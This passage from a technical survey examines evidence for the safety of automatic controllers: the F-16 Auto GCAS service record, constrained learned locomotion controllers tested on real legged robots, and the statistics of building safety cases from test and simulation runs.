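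Unwanted activations therefore affect safety as well as convenience. Suppose a system prevents 98% of ground collisions when switched on, but irritates pilots so much that they switch it off for a fifth of their risky flying. It then prevents only 0.98 × 0.8, or about 78%, of collisions. A system that prevents 90% when switched on would prevent more collisions overall if pilots never switched it off.

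Auto GCAS includes integrity checks meant to stop it from acting on bad data. If the aircraft's navigation fails, the safest response under the system's first priority may be to do nothing, even if the aircraft is about to crash.

### Flight tests

Earlier versions of the system flew for 22 years on an experimental F-16, the AFTI/F-16. According to Skoog, more than 40 pilots evaluated them in over 2,500 automatic recoveries, and in 1995 the system saved the test aircraft.

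The project nevertheless stalled for years because of a faulty analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that nobody had divided the accidents by the hours flown. Once he had the flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

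For the tests that began in 2009, the team planned to cover speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight, and a range of external loads and terrain. They also planned to measure the errors from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot separately. Small errors can matter more in a shallow dive than in a steep one. If the map puts the ground 50 ft too low, the aircraft loses 0.1 seconds of reaction time in the 72-degree dive above, but more than 0.5 seconds in the 10-degree dive.

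The team planned to simulate every run before flying it. The first flights, over smooth terrain, would leave at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. Runs that imitated specific accidents would then reduce this to 3 seconds, 2 seconds and finally no less than 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room monitored altitude, speed and dive angle and could call off a run.

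The research tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is about 16 per flight, so the crews must have deliberately triggered nearly all of them. The total is good evidence that the recovery works when the aircraft needs it, but not that the system avoids activating when it isn't needed.

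The team ran separate tests for unwanted activations. On the last flight, which included the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, a Lockheed engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering the system. This is impressive, but it was one flight, and the Air Force and NASA accounts of the tests include no overall rate of unwanted activations.

### What counts as a save

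The Air Force Safety Center decides whether Auto GCAS prevented a crash. Its spokesman said in 2020 that a review considers all available data and can take up to three months, according to Asia Times.

In one of the clearest cases, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 ft. His instructor, in another F-16, repeatedly called "recover". The student woke, saw the ground and pulled up, but Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright. The instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the system had recovered it. They worked out the sequence afterwards from the video of the pilot's display.

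The first save, in November 2014, is harder to interpret. The pilot was conscious, in a steep dive to fire at a ground target, and helped the recovery by pulling 7 g. The flight data can show when the system acted, but not whether the pilot would have pulled up in time without it.

The latest count comes from December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Israel is buying it for its own F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Earlier counts show how the total grew, including one from AFRL that covers a save in July 2020:

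| Date of count | Aircraft | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 4 | 4 | Shapiro |
| Start of 2018 | 6 | 7 | Heidlauf and colleagues |
| Mid-2020 | 9 | 10 | Asia Times |
| After the July 2020 save | 10 | 11 | AFRL |
| December 2026 | 12 | 13 | NEWSru.co.il |

The number of people is one higher than the number of aircraft because one of the F-16s had two seats.

By the latest count, the system saved ten aircraft in its first six years but only two more in the next six. That count may be out of date. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals on a page that still refers to June 2019 as a future date, so the company has probably been using them for some time.

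The counts also rest on the assumption that everyone on board would have died. In 2016 the Air Force forecast that Auto GCAS would save 14 aircraft and 10 lives over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, presumably because some pilots would have ejected. At that ratio, 12 aircraft would correspond to eight or nine lives rather than 13, although any pilots who were unconscious could not have ejected.

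### Crashes that still happened

Two F-16 pilots died when they flew into the sea or the ground in November and December 2014, as the Air Force was beginning to install Auto GCAS. Another pilot, whom the system saved soon afterwards, knew both of them and wrote that earlier installation might have prevented their deaths.

Older F-16s took longer to equip because their flight-control computers are analog and engineers have to add digital hardware before installing the software. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, while its fleet still lacked Auto GCAS. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028. It gives no cause for the crash, so it is unclear whether the system would have helped.

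A fatal crash in April 2018 looks like the kind of accident Auto GCAS should prevent. A pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, began a descending half-loop from about 5,500 ft, reached 8.56 g and lost consciousness. The aircraft hit the ground about five seconds later. The executive summary of the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the loss of consciousness and does not mention Auto GCAS. What the crash implies about the system depends on whether the aircraft had it and whether it was on.

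Navigation faults are a more fundamental problem because Auto GCAS depends on GPS and inertial data, so a single fault could both disorient the pilot and disable the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan lost GPS satellite tracking, tried to realign the inertial navigation system in flight, became disoriented in cloud at night, and hit the ground. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* lists the GPS fault as a contributing factor but does not mention Auto GCAS. In South Korea in December 2023, a failed navigation unit left another F-16 pilot without the main flight instruments in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

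These cases are reason for caution about the claim in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. AFRL does not explain there how it arrived at the figure. The share of deaths actually prevented also depends on how many aircraft have the system and how often its data are good enough to use.

### The missing crash rate

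Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, said Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the newer models that received it first. AFRL did not support this claim with a crash rate per flight hour.

The figures that the Air Force usually quotes evidently describe the period before Auto GCAS, so they cannot be used to measure its effect. In 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that installation was about to begin and that controlled flight into terrain accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives the same two percentages.

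A convincing comparison would use ground collisions per 100,000 flight hours, before and after installation, for aircraft with and without the system. The older F-16s that had to wait for the system would be a useful comparison group because changes in training or tactics might have affected them too. Mapes had to collect data on flight hours to make the case for Auto GCAS, and the public would need such data to judge how well it has worked.

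More than 600 aircraft had the system by 2016. Even if all 12 saves were real, it has prevented only about one crash a year across that fleet. At that rate, a unit with 20 aircraft would wait about 30 years for a save, so pilots' own experience is a poor guide to how well the system prevents crashes. They would notice unwanted activations much sooner.

### Compared with the benchmark

AeroBench's recovery task has the same roll and 5-g pull-up, but leaves out most of what made the real system hard to build:

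| | AeroBench | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | flat, at altitude zero | stored map of real terrain |
| Aircraft state | exact | estimated from GPS and inertial sensors |
| Payload | changes the aerodynamics in some cases | part of the recovery prediction |
| Start of recovery | fixed by the test case | computed in flight |
| Unwanted recoveries | not scored | second design priority |

A controller that pulled up whenever the nose dropped could pass AeroBench's altitude test and be useless to a fighter pilot. A benchmark would need to include ordinary low-level flights as well as dives, and count how often the system interrupted the ordinary flights, to detect this flaw.

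Another advantage of the service record over a benchmark is that no researcher chose the starting states. The saves happened in real emergencies, with real sensors and pilots who were not expecting them. However, they did not all involve the same software. In 2016, testers were still fixing problems found in service, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades.

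This service record is not evidence for a learned controller such as So and Fan's, because Auto GCAS flies a fixed maneuver that engineers could predict and test hundreds of times. The record would not fully carry over even to an F-16 with a learned pilot and Auto GCAS as its safety filter, because the system's timing relies on human pilots' reluctance to fly with less than about 1.5 seconds to spare. A learned pilot without that reluctance might routinely fly with half a second to spare. Auto GCAS would then interrupt it repeatedly or, if the designers delayed the recovery to avoid this, have less room for error.

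## Hardware tests: constrained controllers on real legged robots

Legged robots provide more direct evidence about learned controllers than Auto GCAS does, because many now walk under controllers trained entirely in simulation. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as widely used but calls certifying the safety of such controllers an open problem, because real robots can do far more than anyone can formally guarantee.

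### From simulator to robot

On benchmark bodies such as Hopper, the controller outputs a torque for each joint. On a real robot it usually outputs a target angle, and a simple motor controller converts this into a torque:

τ = P (q* − q) − D q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, q* is its target angle, q̇ is its speed, and P and D are constants. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target and a damper slowed it down. With P at 85 newton-metres per radian, a stationary joint 0.1 radians short of its target gets a torque of 8.5 newton-metres.

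Frey and colleagues explain that position targets make it easier for a learning algorithm to explore. Position targets also let the motors react between the controller's decisions. On Bolt, a small two-legged robot, the learned controller chooses new targets 50 times a second, and the motor controller updates the torques 10,000 times a second. Position targets are not essential, though. *SATA* presents a controller that outputs torques directly and works on a real robot without further training.

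The simulated motors also have to respond like the real ones. At ETH Zurich, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, match them in three steps:

1. They hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints back and forth, faster and faster, for 20 to 60 seconds while recording the joint angles.
2. They send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different motor parameters.
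3. An evolutionary search adjusts the parameters to minimize the average squared difference between the real and simulated angles.

Each joint has four parameters (inertia, damping, friction and an error in the measured angle), and the whole robot shares one delay. A robot with 12 joints therefore has 49 parameters, and the search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. The estimated delay was 7.5 milliseconds for two of the robots, ANYmal and Tytan.

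In tests on a single motor, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor and within 15% with a weight attached. On the complete Tytan robot, one hip joint's fitted inertia was about four times the value expected from the motor. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the robot's design model. The fitted parameters can thus compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator, so a good match doesn't mean that each parameter is physically correct.

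They then trained three walking controllers for ANYmal that differed only in the motor model. The controller trained without a motor model failed to walk forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. Of the other two, one used the fitted parameters and the other used an existing neural-network model of the motors. Both walked at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. Fitting the parameters required only about 20 seconds of joint-angle data, while the original version of the neural network required about four minutes of data recorded with torque sensors.

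All three controllers were trained without randomized dynamics. Randomization might have kept the one without a motor model from failing, though Bjelonic and colleagues think it would have taken a lot. Frey and colleagues point out that randomization makes a controller learn a compromise that works across many simulated robots but is not the best one for the real robot.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) relied on domain randomization for the Bolt robot. They varied its masses by up to 20% either way, joint friction over a tenfold range, and motor delay from zero to two simulation steps. They found that modeling joint friction and delay was indispensable. Without an accurate friction model, the robot collapsed as soon as they started it. The ETH Zurich method measures both friction and delay, while the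 motors in the standard Hopper benchmark have no delay.

### Constraints on a two-legged robot

Bolt is hard to balance because it has pointed feet, no arms and only three motors per leg. Roux and colleagues trained it under three kinds of constraint:

- For safety, its knees and body must not touch the ground, it must not turn upside down, and it must respect limits on foot force and on each joint's torque, speed and acceleration.
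- For posture, its body, hips and knees must stay within set angles.
- For gait, exactly one foot must be on the ground while it walks, and each foot must stay in the air for a minimum time.

The training method, Constraints as Terminations, reduces future reward whenever the robot breaks a limit. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use the same method and give the reduction as

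δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, max(0, cᵢ) / Cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, Cᵢ is a running estimate of the largest such excess in training, and pᵢ is the largest reduction the designer allows. The algorithm multiplies the reward for this step and all later ones by 1 − δ. If pᵢ is 0.25 and the excess is half the largest so far, the controller loses an eighth of its remaining reward. Designers use a low pᵢ for *soft* limits, which the robot may occasionally exceed, and set it to 1 for *hard* limits, such as a ban on falling.

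A controller can therefore gain by breaking a soft limit if that earns enough extra reward. The method is meant to keep the probability of a violation low, so it is closer to a CMDP budget than to a rule that must hold at every step.

Roux and colleagues pushed the real Bolt more than 300 times with a stick that measured the force. They increased the force until the robot fell, so the falls show the limit of its balance and cannot be turned into a failure rate. As an example of the robot's strength, they cite an impulse equal to 4% of its weight applied for one second. Such a push changes its speed by

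0.04 × 9.81 m/s² × 1 s ≈ 0.39 m/s

In training, random pushes changed the robot's speed by up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. If the example is typical, the real robot withstood pushes about as large as those in training.

Bolt also recovered when someone pulled a carpet from under it, and a separately trained controller made more than 50 jumps in a row. The robot followed speed commands less well. It moved in the right direction but drifted, partly because it had no direct measurement of its forward speed.

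These are good results for such an unstable robot, but they provide little evidence about whether it obeyed its constraints. Roux and colleagues do not report a violation rate, either in simulation or on the robot. They calculate an average foot force of 90% of the robot's weight and take this as confirmation that the force limit held. But the limit applies at every instant, and the average could be 90% even if some landings far exceeded the limit. They also did not test a controller trained without constraints, so the effect of the constraints on the real robot is unknown.

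### Limits on rougher simulated ground

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to walk to a target under lunar gravity and position a robot arm there. They report how often the robot broke each limit, but they did not test the controller on hardware.

The hard limits forbade falls, contact between the ground and anything but the feet, and excessive foot impacts. In 5,000 ten-second runs on the easiest rough terrain, the robot never broke one. The robot did break some soft limits. On hills, it spent more time in breach of them as the slopes grew steeper:

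| Soft limit | Easy hills | Average hills | Hard hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body speed above 0.25 m/s | 11.66% | 13.79% | 15.14% |
| Leg joints too far from normal posture | 5.22% | 5.95% | 8.16% |
| Loaded foot sliding | 2.55% | 2.89% | 3.50% |
| Excessive knee torque | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.022% |

The figures for hills cover only soft limits, so the record of no hard violations does not extend to them.

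The speed violations come largely from the task's design. Targets can be 2.5 metres away and a run lasts ten seconds, so a robot would have to move at the 0.25 m/s limit for the whole run to reach the furthest ones, with no time to speed up or recover from a stumble. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues consider some violations the right compromise, since a robot that always obeyed the limit could not reach those targets. Longer runs would remove much of this conflict and show how well the controller can obey the limit when it has enough time.

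On easy rough ground, a controller trained with no soft limits exceeded the knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the constrained controller. The difference in foot sliding was much smaller, 4.27% against 2.52%. The constraints probably helped less there because a controller directly influences its own torques, while sliding also depends on the ground.

The percentages measure time and cannot be converted into safety rates. A foot that slides for 3.5% of a ten-second run slides for 0.35 seconds, and the sliding could happen in every run or only in a few bad ones.

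### Enforcing limits after training

Engineers can also enforce limits on the finished controller while the robot is walking. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, did this on a six-legged, 30-kilogram robot. Their learned controller proposes joint positions, and a second program calculates torques 500 times a second according to a list of priorities:

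1. Obey the laws of motion and the limits on torque and joint angle.
2. Follow the learned controller's proposal.
3. Keep the feet from slipping.
4. Keep the body steady.

The program satisfies a lower priority only as far as the higher ones allow. The torque limit therefore overrides the learned controller, which in turn overrides the rule against slipping. Engineers can change the limits without retraining the controller.

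Wang and colleagues compared this method with three others in a different simulator from the one used in training. Each method had ten trials on a 20-degree slope and ten on stairs. They counted a hazardous event whenever a foot slipped more than 4 centimetres, a joint collided, or a torque exceeded 20 newton-metres:

| Method | Slips | Joint collisions | Excess torque | Stairs climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
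| Conventional model-based control | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Simple reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 5 | none |
| Reinforcement learning that adapts to terrain | 2 | 6 | 6 | all |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 0 | all |

Their method had three hazardous events in 20 trials, against 14 for each of the other learned controllers. One trial could contain several events, so at least 17 of the 20 trials had none. The conventional controller had two hazardous events, but it climbed only half the slopes and none of the stairs.

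In the hardware comparison, the robot was told to walk at 1 m/s over foam padding covered with oiled plastic, with its feet also wrapped in plastic. It used the same learned controller with and without the priority program. Without the program, the robot slipped badly after about eight seconds, exceeded its torque limit and had a joint collision. With it, the robot stayed within the torque limit and had no joint collisions.

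The difference fits the method's design, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated the test, so the test gives no violation rate for the robot. They also walked the robot over ice, snow, sand and stairs, again without counting violations. When they restricted the hip joints too much, the robot could no longer reach the requested speed.

### Running past obstacles

*Agile But Safe* (2024) reports obstacle-avoidance results as collision figures from simulation and success counts from a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. One learned controller drives the robot towards a goal as fast as it can. A second network uses the reach-avoid recursion described earlier to estimate whether that controller is about to cause a collision. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system searches for a safe speed and direction, and a recovery controller takes over to follow them.

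A camera supplies depth images, which another network reduces to 11 distances ahead of the robot. The simulated tests put eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, much more tightly packed than in most of the training:

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running controller alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
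| Running controller with safeguard | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Lagrange multiplier method | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The safeguard hardly changed how often the robot reached its goal. Mostly, it turned collisions into runs that ended safely but too late. The three controllers would have looked about equal if compared only on how often they reached the goal, but the unprotected one collided nearly four times as often as the protected one.

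The collision rate also depended on how collisions were labelled in training. Labelling only the moment of impact as a failure gave a rate of 14.7%. Raising the danger value gradually over the ten steps before impact reduced it to 5.7%, because the network could then learn from the steps leading up to a collision.

On the real Go1, the protected controller succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. Its one collision in the corridor involved objects that the vision network had not detected. As in simulation, the unprotected controller ran fastest but collided more, and the multiplier method was slower. The collision rate was lower than in simulation, but the real sites were easier than the simulated course, so the lower rate does not show that the robot was safer in reality.

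The running controller's top speed fell from 4.0 m/s in simulation to 3.1 m/s on the robot. Another controller, trained to follow speed commands, had almost the same top speed in simulation, 4.1 m/s, but reached only 2.5 m/s on the robot. When training did not include random disturbances to the motor torques, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running.

The network that predicts collisions was trained with stationary obstacles, so an object that moves too fast for the recovery controller to dodge may still hit the robot.

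*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) prepares a robot for disturbances by training two networks against each other. One learns to keep the robot safe, while the other learns to make it fail with pushes and errors in the simulated physics. Before the real robot acts, the filter simulates a short contest between the two networks. It blocks the proposed action if the simulated robot fails or does not reach a stable stance in time.

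The filter uses all 36 state variables of a four-legged robot. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on two real robot models by tugging them and walking them over terrain that was not in the simulator. Only one contest between the controller and an opponent is run because a controller that beats the worst possible opponent would beat any other. However, the opponent is also a learned network and may not have found the worst attack, so winning does not prove that the controller is safe.

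For walking humanoids, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use data from the real robot. They recorded a Unitree G1 walking without obstacles and trained a model of the difference between the motion they commanded and the motion they got. Their filter then adjusts the speed commands to satisfy

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ α h(xₖ)

where h is positive at a safe distance from an obstacle and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, the expected value of h may fall by at most 10% per step. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

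exp(αᴷh₀/δ) · (σ²K/λ)^(λ/δ²), where λ = αᴷh₀δ + σ²K

Here h₀ is the starting value of h, σ² limits its variance at each step, and δ limits how far it can fall below its expected value. If the robot starts 1 metre from the limit, with σ at 0.05 metres and δ at 0.1, then making the controller slightly more cautious by raising α from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the bound over ten steps from about 18% to 1.2%.

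Yang and colleagues report that this filter did better in controlled hardware tests than one without the learned model, and that the robot avoided pedestrians outdoors. The bound depends on the recorded data, so it may fail on a floor more slippery than any in the recordings. It covers only the robot's position relative to obstacles, so it does not limit the chance of a fall.

More recent work still cannot test every method on a robot. *SafeMind* (2026) describes experiments on the Unitree A1 and ANYmal C with all computing on board, but it leaves some competing methods out of the hardware tests, partly because of computation too slow for the robot's control rate.

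### What fails on a robot and what the benchmarks penalize

None of the controllers in these hardware tests was trained on Safety Hopper, Safety HalfCheetah or a Safety-Gymnasium speed task. A controller trained on those tasks could not run directly on a Go1 or Bolt, because these robots have different joints and move in three dimensions. A method can still transfer, as the reach-avoid recursion did to the Go1.

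The problems on real robots also differ from those that the walking benchmarks score:

| Problem | Example on hardware | Closest benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Bolt after strong pushes | height and tilt limits in So and Fan's Hopper |
| Slipping | six-legged robot on oiled plastic | none |
| Excess torque or joint collision | same robot | effort penalty in Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah, but no safety limit |
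| Undetected obstacle | Go1 in a dim corridor | none for missed detections |
| Too little battery current | ANYmal while running | none |

When Bjelonic and colleagues tried to make ANYmal run, it reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because the battery could not supply more than 32 amperes. In the speed tasks, the simulated motors never run short of power.

Heat affects motors more slowly. Bjelonic and colleagues warn that temperature and wear change the motor parameters, so a simulator that matches a cool, new robot may become less accurate as the robot works and ages. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set their torque limits partly to prevent overheating. The benchmarks don't model motor temperature, so a controller can work the simulated motors hard in every run without any lasting effect.

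Some of these omissions would be easy to correct. The lunar simulation penalizes a foot that slides while carrying weight, and a designer could add the same penalty to Ant or Humanoid because MuJoCo already computes the contact forces and foot speeds. Missed obstacles would be harder to add, because the benchmark would have to simulate a camera in poor light and the time needed to process each image.

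## From test results to a safety case: statistics and standards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. Test runs are the most direct evidence, but a controller that has never failed in testing may still fail later. The number of runs limits how high its failure rate could be.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high, such a clean record is very unlikely, so statisticians rule out every value of p for which its chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out is

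p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% confidence bound, which means a tester who always followed the rule would set it too low at most one time in 20.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

The first row applies to the 14 Guardrails test points on the X-62A, and the last row applies to the 5,000 runs in which the simulated lunar robot broke no hard limit. Each run lasted ten seconds, for a total of about 14 hours. An hour contains 360 such runs, so at a failure rate of 0.06% per run, the robot could still break a hard limit about once every 4.6 hours.

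The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. In at least two of the 14 flight test points, the load factor briefly exceeded its limit. If those two count as failures, the failure rate could be as high as 39%. Testers therefore need to define failure before they see the results.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the machine will work. The flight tests meet neither assumption well. All 14 test points came from five flights of one aircraft, so several shared the same weather, and the test team chose the points rather than sampling them at random from ordinary flying. Simulated runs are easier to make independent, but the 5,000 lunar runs all used the easiest rough terrain, so the bound applies only to that terrain.

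### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on airliner systems, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its effect:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
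| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has roughly 100 potentially fatal failure conditions, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one accident in a billion hours.

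By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would require three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. The FAA treats such numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic.

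This arithmetic works for parts that break, but not for design mistakes, which the FAA classes as errors rather than failures. Engineers can find the mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. For complex systems, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a planned process of writing down every requirement, checking that none are missing, and verifying that the design meets them. If a neural network steers an aircraft into the ground while all its hardware works, the cause is closer to a design mistake than to a broken part, and a second copy of the network would probably do the same.

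The FAA's figures apply to airliners, not to fighters or walking robots, but they give an idea of how far a few thousand simulated runs fall short of the standard society expects of machines that carry people.

### Measuring the gap on a walking robot

A clean record in simulation limits the failure rate in the simulator. It becomes evidence about the robot only if someone also measures how much the two differ. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a four-legged robot and for the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. Their simulator was very simple and treated each robot as a point that moves forward and turns. They measured the gap on the four-legged robot as follows:

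1. The robot walks to a random position and stops.
2. It receives a random command for walking speed and turning rate.
3. After 0.1 seconds, the researchers compare its position and heading with the simulator's prediction.
4. They repeat this 100 times and take the largest difference as the measured gap.

The same statistics apply as for a test record with no failures. If more than 3% of all differences were larger than the measured gap, the chance that 100 random measurements would include none of them would be below 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. So, with 95% confidence, at least 97% of future differences under the same conditions will be no larger than the gap. On the Robotarium, 600 measurements raised the 97% to 99.5%, and a further check with 2,400 measurements was consistent with that result.

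The researchers then added a random error, up to the size of the gap, to every step of the simulation. They tried at least ten controller designs on random obstacle courses until they had one for each robot that was safe in at least 99% of simulated runs, with 95% confidence. Trying that many designs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, but a further 20,000 simulated courses confirmed the result. On hardware, the four-legged robot completed 10 random courses and the wheeled robots completed 40, all without a collision. By themselves, the hardware runs show only that the failure rates are below 26% for the four-legged robot and 7% for the wheeled robots, with 95% confidence.

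The 97% applies to single steps, so the theorems don't establish Akella and colleagues' conclusion that their method gives controllers an arbitrarily high probability of behaving safely on hardware. A course can take up to 200 steps, and if 3% of steps exceed the gap, about six would do so on a course of that length. The simulated errors are also random at each step and largely cancel out, while a real robot's steady drift to the left would add up.

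### Comparing whole runs

Engineers can avoid the problem with single steps by comparing whole runs. For example, they might send a robot through 100 random obstacle courses, simulate each course, and record the smallest distance to an obstacle in the real and simulated runs. If the largest difference between these distances on any course is d = 12 centimetres, then with 95% confidence, at least 97% of future runs under the same conditions will differ from their simulations by at most 12 centimetres. The simulated clearance must therefore exceed d. If the simulated robot clears every obstacle by 20 centimetres, a real robot within that limit has at least 8 centimetres to spare, but if the simulated clearance is 10 centimetres, the real robot may hit something.

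Suppose the engineers simulate 5,000 more courses and the clearance is above 12 centimetres in all of them. A real run can end in a collision only if its simulated clearance is 12 centimetres or less, or if the real and simulated clearances differ by more than 12 centimetres. The limits on these two events are 0.06% and 3%, so the collision rate is at most 3.06%. The confidence falls to 90%, because either limit could be wrong. More simulations could not bring the total below 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 paired runs.

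A hundred real runs without a collision would also have given a limit of 3%, so the comparison does not reduce the number of hardware runs needed for a given limit. It does let engineers avoid dangerous runs, because they can mark the obstacles on the floor with tape and measure how close the robot comes to them, much as the Guardrails team used a virtual fence.

The bound holds only for the conditions in which the engineers collected the pairs. It no longer holds with a new controller, which may take the robot into states where the simulator is less accurate, or with new terrain, a heavier load, worn motors or a retuned simulator. Leaving out runs that went badly also invalidates it. The single-step method is slightly more flexible because its random commands do not come from any particular controller. But its 97% figure applies only to that mix of commands, and a controller that makes mostly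 sharp turns might exceed the gap far more than 3% of the time.

### Newer ways to combine simulation and reality

When a simulator is accurate in some states and poor in others, a single figure for the gap is needlessly large for the accurate ones. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) estimates a gap that varies with the state and the command, and allows for random behaviour. Sangeerth and colleagues compared a simple model of a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, with a more detailed simulator. From one starting position, a controller based on their earlier method, which ignored randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller hit none. Their theorem covers only the average path, so the evidence about individual runs comes from the new controller's collision-free runs, which put an upper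 limit of 0.3% on the collision rate from that position.

The published gap is hard to reconcile with the result. In each 0.01-second step, the robot can drive at most 1 centimetre, but the gap allows an error of about 11 centimetres. No controller could guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles if errors could move it about eleven times as far as its wheels can. The experiment's controller therefore probably used a smaller gap or a longer step. The experiment compared a model with a simulator, so the gap between that simulator and a real TurtleBot remains unmeasured.

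Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use paired trials to correct the simulator's average:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated trials but does 10 percentage points worse on hardware than in simulation in the paired trials, its estimated real success rate is 80%. A test of the method on a robot arm that picks up objects used 60 paired trials. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. At a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about 20%. With no correlation there was no reduction, because the simulated scores gave no information about which real trials would go well.

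A third method treats every possible failure rate as a claim to bet against. In Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money for each claimed rate μ. Each real run multiplies that money by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is a stake chosen before the run. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Once the money reaches 20, the tester rules out that rate. Simulators only help to choose the stakes, so a bad simulator makes the final range wider but not wrong. The tester can also check the result after every run and stop at any time.

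However, even a perfect simulator cannot improve the bound when the tests produce no failures. The largest bet on success multiplies the money by 1/(1 − μ) after each run without a failure. The money reaches 20 times its starting value when (1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the formula at the start of this section. Fourteen test points without a failure therefore still leave an upper limit of 19% on the failure rate.

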